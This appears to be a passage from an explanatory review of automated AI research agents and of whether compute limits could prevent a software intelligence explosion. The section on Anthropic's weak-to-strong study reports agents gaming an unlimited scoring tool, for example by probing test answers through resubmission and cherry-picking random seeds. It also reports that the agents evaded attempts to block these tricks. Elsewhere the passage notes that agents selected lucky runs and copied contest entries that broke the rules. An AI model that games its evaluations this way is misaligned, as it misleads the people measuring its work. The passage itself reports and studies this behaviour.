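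Si and colleagues at Stanford ran a larger search on two tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed ideas, wrote the code for them and saw the results. In each of about ten rounds, a model produced both new ideas and variants of ideas that had already beaten the baseline, and the share of variants grew over time.

| Task | Baseline | Best result from the search | Best human result |
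|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Train the speedrun model to the target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

On mathematics, the automated researchers competed against a class of Stanford graduate students who had the same assignment. Sonnet produced the winning method by removing parts of GRPO, including its limit on how far one batch can move the model, and then tuning the settings. The method beat the best student's by only 0.6 points, on the same problems that the search had used to choose among 500 ideas. The model being trained was also from the Qwen2.5-Math family, which had improved even with random rewards.

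On the speedrun task, the search reached a time that human contestants had beaten by November 2024. Each model tried 800 ideas, and each idea took 25 minutes on eight GPUs. That comes to about 2,700 GPU-hours per model, which is at most two-fifths of the compute-poor line.

Most of the ideas changed the algorithm and not just its settings. In five of the six combinations of model and task, these ideas did worse on average than changes to settings, but in four of the six they produced the best single result. Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose better ideas, with the experiments' results as the reward. The average idea improved, but the best one didn't. By the end of training on the speedrun task, 119 of the 128 ideas in a round were one of two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. Si and colleagues didn't test whether any of the ideas worked in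 larger models.

### Agents in public contests

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked agents to reproduce 19 successive records set by speedrun contestants, and the best agents recovered less than half of the speedup. Agents later helped set four records, which METR classified as shallow or moderate changes, such as faster low-level code. One of these agents, Station, also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

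Published records leave out failed attempts, so METR (2026) ran six agents itself, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. To compare the agents with people by cost, it used estimates from two experienced contestants, which implied that a 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same speedup. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

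The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, even $3,000 corresponds to a speedup of only about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, because the agents had selected lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and METR judged about 70% of them good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept. METR's estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and its agents used GPUs wastefully, but it judged that a set-up that wasted less compute probably wouldn't increase the largest speedup they reached.

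Agents did set records when they had more compute and access to other people's work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Entrants in this version can change little except the optimizer and its settings. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments on 14,000 H200-hours. An H200 is an H100 with more memory, so this was about twice the compute-poor line. Opus reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

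Much of the winning recipe came from people. It relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contestant had posted. Opus found the recipe only because Prime Intellect had restarted the agent after it stopped working. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent could improve on the baseline.

The agents also rejected some ideas too soon. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, and Prime Intellect thinks this is why they gave up on Soap early in the project. The final record used Soap for some of the model's matrices.

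Prime Intellect repeated the test without internet access for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. It made 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200s. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, when the human record was already down to 2,600. The table shows the best run for some of the models.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Share of the gap to the human record | Length of run in days |
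|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable's run took about 1,700 GPU-hours, a quarter of the compute-poor line. The ranking is approximate, because two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, more than the difference between Fable and Opus 5 at that point. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the figures reflect a model's best performance rather than its typical performance.

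GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read human entries. Its August run was much shorter and had less help from staff, but the difference in results suggests that the May result relied heavily on other people's ideas.

Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas in August, but the stronger models ran better experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run, or blamed the idea when the problem was a bug in their own code. Stronger models repeated tests that gave borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable also tested pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

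Agents also took part in Parameter Golf, an eight-week OpenAI contest. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a language model that, together with its code, fitted in 16 megabytes. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries, and the vast majority of them mentioned using agents. OpenAI doesn't report results for agents working alone, so the contest is better evidence about people with agents than about automated researchers. Many entries made small changes to the leading ones. Some agents copied high-scoring entries that had broken the rules and then tried to improve them. A few entries introduced new components, including a tokenizer that stores capital letters separately.

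One ten-minute run takes 1.3 H100-hours, but the contest as a whole wasn't compute-poor. A sponsor provided $1 million of compute, which at $3 per H100-hour is nearly 50 times the compute-poor threshold.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers

The largest reported advantage for agents over people comes from Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. This Anthropic project is separate from the Stanford comparison of optimizers, which is by a different Wen. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that Anthropic wants to know how people could oversee AI systems smarter than themselves, and whether AI could help solve that problem.

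The experiments used a small model in place of the human supervisor. The small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, labels examples, and a stronger model with 4 billion parameters learns from those imperfect labels. For example, the models may have to choose the better of two chatbot answers. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

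If the teacher gets 60% right, and the student would get 80% right after training on correct labels, then a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Each agent ran its own experiments and shared its code and findings with the others. The work cost about $18,000, including Claude usage. Even if all that money had gone to renting H100s at $3 an hour, the compute would have been under the compute-poor line.

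People still made one important choice, giving each agent a different, loosely defined research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions, and scored lower. Detailed instructions also made the results worse.

The comparison with people favored the agents. The human researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also had far more working hours and could check their score without limit. The study therefore shows that agents can beat a week of careful tuning, but not that they would beat researchers who had the same time and freedom.

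Unlimited scoring also let the agents cheat in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct.
- On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they needed neither the teacher's labels nor the student's judgement.
- One agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best, and used it to train the next.
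- Agents changed their answer to a single test question and submitted again. If the score rose, the new answer was right.

Wen and colleagues tried to block these tricks, but the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers ran the main search on chatbot answers because that dataset was hardest to exploit, and used mathematics and coding to check the finished methods. The best method worked on both, but another worked only on mathematics because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were worse for code.

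They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's own guess, and trains on the corrected labels. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they extracted the model's guesses badly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. This method also wasn't the best from the original search, where it had a PGR of 0.78, so the test doesn't show whether the best method would have worked in production.

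### Fixing alignment failures

Anthropic had more success with transfer in an August 2026 study, although the test models were not at production scale. Claude agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic reports that the agents found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. The best methods also improved results on tests the agents had not targeted, including an automated audit that puts the model through long, adversarial conversations.

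On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while the human researchers' best method closed 20%. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search, or 4.5 times according to Anthropic's technical report. This is better evidence of transfer than the single production test provided. But frontier developers' models are far more than five times larger than a university's, and Anthropic was evaluating its own system.

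### An open-ended test

All of these agents could check a score to see whether an idea had worked. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without such a score. It gave agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed each result as a conference submission.

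One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data that differ from the data it has seen. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of Claude, and separate GPU credits.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. Most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

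Kirgis and colleagues identified five causes of failure in the agents' logs:

- **Poor judgement about quality.** The agents drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning it.
- **Failure to start again.** The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could exist.
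- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.
- **Forgotten instructions.** Both papers were over the page limit, and the persona agent explored for five hours after planning 42.

Both reviewers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The problem was that the agents gave up on good ideas after weak tests, starting with the most ambitious. Unlike the weak-to-strong agents, they didn't cheat, and they reported negative results honestly, perhaps because there was no score to exploit.

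A second test, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about tables, went wrong in much the same way. The agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. But it found a real dataset to work with, while the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes to the data.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The original researchers had spent months on the work and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also point out that frontier research may depend less on open-ended questions than on improving well-defined scores. They couldn't use Fable 5 because Anthropic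 had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. In the August speedrun test, Fable closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, so a newer model might do better on open questions too.

### Recombination and new ideas

Most of the agents' successes came from tuning or combining known parts, including the best speedrun recipes and, judging by the published examples, the 20 changes from autoresearch. The best-known human results changed the problem itself. FlashAttention targeted memory traffic instead of arithmetic, and DPO removed the reward model. An agent assigned to build a more accurate reward model would have had no reason to look for DPO.

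The difference is only one of degree, because FlashAttention, DPO and Muon also built on existing techniques. Inventions are uncommon among people too. METR classified only a third of the speedrun records from January 2025 onwards as inventions, and it found that the four credited to agents looked much like other recent entries. Agents have run a few thousand experiments without inventing anything comparable to Muon, but this is weak evidence that they can't.

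Prime Intellect's requirement for new ideas is the most direct test of novelty in these studies, and the agents failed it. But their ideas had to improve a recipe that many people had already tuned, on a task that measures only how fast a small model learns. The weak-to-strong study offers some evidence of novelty. Several methods succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail, though these methods too combined published techniques. For one method, which reached a PGR of 0.93, the agent looked inside the strong model for a pattern that separates true from false answers, then improved a LoRA adapter by random trial and error instead of gradients.

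Si and colleagues also noticed that some of their models' ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months. For example, Opus proposed mixing information from the two or three preceding tokens into each token before attention, much like the "canon layers" in a recent paper. They didn't assess novelty systematically, but such cases suggest that agents can propose ideas researchers consider worth publishing. In both the speedrun and the open-ended test, the agents had more trouble judging which ideas deserved a second experiment than proposing them.

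### Use in frontier models

Reports that AI-found methods have reached frontier models come mainly from the companies that built the systems. METR mentions that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best, sped up GPU code. Google has said it used faster code of this kind to train its Gemini models. Like FlashAttention, such code needs no large training run to validate it, so automated research is likely to have an early effect there. But these speedups don't show that agents can find changes to what a model learns that still help at scale.

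OpenAI's claim for GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to assess. In July 2026 the company said Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's main technical document on the model, doesn't mention this contribution. Even if accurate, the claim is about saved labour and doesn't identify a new method that other developers could test.

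## What the record implies for many cheap automated researchers

Small groups have found methods that frontier developers use, and AI agents can already run experiments as large as many of those groups ran. Thousands of automated researchers, each with a little compute, would find many more such methods only if a shortage of ideas is what limits progress, results from small models carry over to large ones, somebody pays for the large tests, and the automated researchers are cheap to run.

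Automated researchers could be numerous. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a company able to train a frontier model could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years.

The same report gives a toy model in which automated researchers improve the software they run on. One researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. If each takes 1.5 times as many, efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months. If each takes three times as many, progress slows down, with the doublings taking 2, 3 and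 then 4.5 months.

Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate for image recognition, in which each doubling of cumulative research effort produced roughly 1.4 doublings of efficiency. Progress would speed up at any value above 1, but the range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Papers in the toy model also take no compute. The researchers who advanced image recognition had more compute each year, so some of the gains in the estimate came from bigger experiments rather than more research effort. Forethought treats the fixed supply of compute for experiments as one of two main obstacles, along with the months it can take to train each new model.

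### Most published improvements don't transfer

FlashAttention, DPO and Muon succeeded, but many more proposals did not. Studies that retest published methods under equal conditions give some idea of how many fail.

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer by rebuilding them in one Google codebase. It compared each version with a standard model of 223 million parameters, keeping the training settings fixed. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were usually minor, such as a new activation function, or made the model bigger or slower. Several of the other helpful changes had come from the same codebase, which suggests that a method's gain can depend on details of the code around it.

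Implementation errors probably don't explain the failures. The group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

The study is also evidence in favour of small experiments. The changes that helped included SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts, all now common in large models. Each pre-training run took at most about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, so 40 runs would total at most about a fifth of the compute-poor line.

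*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key et al., 2023) found one reason why published gains can be illusory. The learning rate usually falls to almost nothing by the end of a run, and a model reaches its best performance only then. Suppose a new method finishes its planned steps in 18 hours, while standard training needs 24. Comparing the two at 18 hours is misleading because the standard run still has a high learning rate. A standard run planned to last 18 hours might have done just as well as the new method.

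Kaddour and colleagues therefore gave every method a fixed time budget and finished lowering the learning rate by the time it ran out. They tested six ways of speeding up training, each on a single GPU. The table shows how three of them scored on a collection of language tasks, with a model about the size of the one in Narang's study.

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
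| Layer stacking | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking, which trains a shallow model and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, was far ahead after six hours but slightly behind after 24. Sophia, an optimizer whose inventors had reported faster training than AdamW, was behind at every budget. Because an early lead like layer stacking's can disappear, an automated researcher with a short time limit could easily choose the wrong method. Even a full day on an A100 provides only about 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

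*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) repeated Narang's exercise with newer methods and larger models. It tested 19 modifications (the paper's count of 20 includes the baseline). Each model had 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 23 billion tokens, and was scored by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three baseline runs with different random seeds showed how much the score varied by chance.

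Six methods seemed to beat the baseline. But testing 19 useless changes at the usual 5% significance level gives a 62% chance that at least one will look like a success. After Zhao and colleagues corrected for this, only two improvements remained: Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation steps. Five methods made the model significantly worse. When the group then trained some of the methods at 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm became unstable and failed with all three seeds.

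| Method | Change in accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters (points) | Change at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | +0.7 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Attention residuals | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 | −18.0 |

The other methods may still be useful. At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising methods that finished training beat the baseline. The best of them, QK-Norm with GeGLU, had looked unremarkable in the smaller model. Zhao's group ran the larger baseline only once, so it may have done poorly by chance. But the smaller test may also have been too noisy to detect real gains of half a point.

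A small test can reject a good idea as well as accept a bad one. Moonshot's Kimi team, which developed attention residuals, reported that they improved a large mixture-of-experts model. The method might help only at scale, or it might need different settings, since Zhao and colleagues didn't tune any method separately.

The choice of score matters too. Sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the model's accuracy by 16 points. In most contests that agents have entered, they could see only the loss.

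The runs that Zhao and colleagues describe took roughly 9 × 10^21 FLOP, estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token. Testing 19 ideas with reasonable care at two modest sizes therefore used almost the whole compute-poor budget. Even ideas that pass such tests can lose much of their value in larger models, as Muon seems to have.

### An example with 10,000 ideas

Suppose a company gives its automated researchers 10^25 FLOP for experiments. They test 10,000 ideas with 10^19 FLOP each, then test the best 2% with 10^22 FLOP each, and the best 10% of those with 10^24 FLOP each. These pass rates are invented, but they show where the compute goes.

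| Stage | FLOP per test | Tests for 10,000 ideas | Total FLOP | Tests for 100,000 ideas | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^19 | 10,000 | 10^23 | 100,000 | 10^24 |
| Medium | 10^22 | 200 | 2 × 10^24 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Large | 10^24 | 20 | 2 × 10^25 | 200 | 2 × 10^26 |

With 10,000 ideas, the small tests take 1% of the budget, but the large tests would take twice the budget. After running the small and medium tests, the company would have enough compute left for only seven of the 20 large ones. With 100,000 ideas, the medium tests alone would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would run out of compute before starting any large tests.

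On average, testing an idea takes

10^19 + 0.02 × 10^22 + 0.002 × 10^24 ≈ 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP

which is about 220 times the compute of its first experiment. At these pass rates the budget covers about 4,500 ideas. Adding more automated researchers wouldn't change that.

A leading company has far more than 10^25 FLOP available. Half of the chips that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do that much computation in about eight hours at 40% utilisation. In a year, they could do enough for more than four million ideas. But a final test at 10^24 FLOP uses only a 500th of Grok 4's training compute, and a company might want a bigger one before changing a run as large as Grok 4's. With final tests at 10^26 FLOP, a year of compute on the same chips would be enough for about 50,000 ideas.

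Better selection would save a lot of compute. Suppose that four of the 20 ideas in the last stage really work. If the researchers could recognise those four after the medium tests, the large tests would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the whole project 6.1 × 10^24, well within the budget.

Better selection would also make extra ideas more useful. If the researchers could pick the best 200 of 100,000 ideas after the small tests, and the best four of those after the medium tests, the total compute would be only 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The company would still end up with four methods, but they should be better.

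How much the best idea improves when more are tried depends on how widely the ideas vary. If their gains follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 ideas is on average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100,000 is about 4.4, which is a small improvement for ten times as many ideas. But a few ideas may be worth vastly more than the rest. If gains follow a power law in which gains at least twice as large are a quarter as common, trying ten times as many ideas makes the best one about three times as good.

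A company can skip the large tests for exact methods such as FlashAttention. It can also test several of the other methods in the same run. Testing 20 methods four at a time, in five runs, would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the 2 × 10^25 needed for 20 separate runs. But one unstable method, such as HybridNorm, could ruin the run for the other three.

### Can labour replace compute?

The example has fixed pass rates, whereas real researchers would respond to a shortage of compute by designing better experiments. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

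Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute for experiments, L is the amount of research labour, and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L all equal 1 today. ρ determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with compute fixed at K = 1, the pace can never rise above α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), this ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace, when ρ = −0.2, and 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6 times, when ρ = −0.4. The table gives the pace for different amounts of labour.

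| ρ | 10 times the labour | 900 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 30 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch AI took the figure of −0.4 from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, and argued that bottlenecks this strong would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

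Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Studies of ρ often rely on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise around whatever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that automated researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

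Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that ability. A sceptic could object that only experiments close in size to a frontier run are informative, and a better algorithm doesn't make those smaller. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen because training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute.

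This answer is weaker than it looks, because scale-dependent gains can keep measured efficiency rising even when researchers are finding less.

Davidson's remaining argument is that the ceilings are implausibly low. With unlimited expert labour, a company could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of its software, so he doubts that the ceiling could be below ten. But the formula was supposed to estimate how much these measures would help. He accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

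Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would probably not hold back the early stages of a software intelligence explosion. He thinks the choice of ρ within that range makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. With 900 times the labour, though, the formula gives 10 times the baseline pace if ρ is −0.2 and 30 times if ρ is 0. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on fixed hardware.

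### Two conflicting estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory figures with data from AI companies. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

F is a CES function of research compute and labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for wasted effort when many people work in parallel. The exponent φ measures whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), in place of ρ, so a negative ρ corresponds to a σ below 1.

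If σ is below 1, extra labour can't push F past its ceiling, and progress explodes only if φ is greater than 1. But if φ is greater than 1, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ be greater than 1.

They estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. As compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company buys more compute per researcher, and σ measures how much more. If the relative price of compute halves, compute per researcher rises sixfold when σ is 2.58 and by a factor of 1.6 when σ is 0.7.

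The data had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means labour can replace compute quite easily, so a shortage of compute need not prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. Although compute got cheaper, frontier runs grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. For example, if the price of compute halves while the runs grow tenfold, an experiment costs five times as much. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers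 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI that year suggest that experiments took more compute than final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

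The assumption weakens the second estimate most. It gives every company the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, so we can't learn from the data what companies do when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong for this reason. There is also reason to doubt the first estimate. If compute alone were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ much, but it fell from 2.58 to below zero. Better estimates would need the companies' own records of what they use for experiments.

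### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional compute. The researchers guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

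That range rules out very little. In the CES function with equal weights, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labour implies a ρ of about −1, and a 20-fold speedup implies about −0.07.

Most of the five thought that the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. They expected the biggest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often costs more than running it. One also thought that talent limited fine-tuning more than compute did, which fits the history of DPO and QLoRA.

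The researchers disagreed about selection, which matters so much in the example with 10,000 ideas. One argued that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, and that automated researchers might find more of the exceptional ones.

The interviewers reached the five through their own contacts, and Forethought thinks the group best represents researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews also took place before anyone had seen agents like those of 2026.

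*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post, reaches a similar number by a different method, comparing three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a frontier company | Mixed, as at a frontier company | All among the best in the world |
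| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of work into one calendar year. SlowCorp has much less labour than a normal company, NormalCorp. The post guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If having less labour slows progress tenfold, having more should speed it up by a similar factor, unless today's companies happen to be at a point where extra labour suddenly stops helping. The post's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20 times.

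A CES function with a negative ρ has such a point. SlowCorp has 250 times less labour than NormalCorp, even ignoring staff quality. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, cutting labour by a factor of 250 makes progress 57 times slower, but raising it by the same factor makes progress only 4.4 times faster. The post gives the similar example of a wheat farm that would suffer badly with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Its author doubts that AI research is like this, because researchers' compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and neither compute nor labour has become useless.

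One commenter objected that the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown in the same way. The author replied that automated researchers could aim for a smaller frontier run of about 10^25 FLOP and do many experiments near that size. They would have perhaps a thousandfold less training compute, which the author equates to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter answered that GPT-2 was too weak for developing reasoning models. But 10^25 FLOP is about half of what GPT-4 took, and DPO, Muon and GRPO all work in far smaller models.

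### Universities as an imperfect natural experiment

University AI research already resembles this situation, with many researchers and little compute. Forethought guesses that hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of AI software research, though few of them work on frontier capabilities. In Barnett's catalogue, academics account for seven of the 36 innovations in two frontier models and their predecessors. That is a small contribution for so much effort, but university researchers differ from automated ones in ways that could make this record misleading.

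Several differences suggest that automated researchers would do better than academics have. Academics need to publish, which gives them more reason to invent new methods than to carefully retest old ones. A company could tell automated researchers to look for anything that works, however dull. Academics also can't see frontier developers' code or failed experiments, so they may work on problems that a developer doesn't have or solved long ago. And many of the best academics move to companies, so their later inventions are credited to industry.

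Other differences make the academic record look too favourable. DPO, STaR and TinyZero all relied on pre-trained models that other organisations had released for free. Academics are also more varied than copies of one model, whose ideas became very repetitive in the Stanford search for faster training methods.

Unlike a graduate student, an automated researcher uses GPU time to think, because it runs on the same kind of chips as its experiments. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes that an automated researcher working at human speed would take up a fifth of an H100. A 40-hour week would then use eight H100-hours, about as much as one experiment at 10^19 FLOP. On that assumption, thinking takes little compute compared with testing.

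Current agents can cost much more. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents $3,000 of model use for a single research question. At $3 per H100-hour, that would buy 1,000 hours, or about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If each of 10,000 ideas needed that much, the thinking alone would take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the entire experiment budget in the earlier example. This overstates the compute, because the price includes the developer's profit and one agent can explore many ideas. But Forethought considers the possibility that the first fully automated researchers will need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

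### Companies with a tenth of the compute

Smaller AI companies are a closer match for automated researchers than universities are, because their staff have full-time engineering support and their own large-scale training code. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls these companies "compute-poor", meaning they have around a tenth of the leaders' compute, which is still far more than 10^22 FLOP. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

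These companies have produced important methods, including DeepSeek's GRPO. A company with less compute has more reason to try a risky method that might save a lot of it, since a failed run costs less. But Epoch AI doubts that such companies innovate faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

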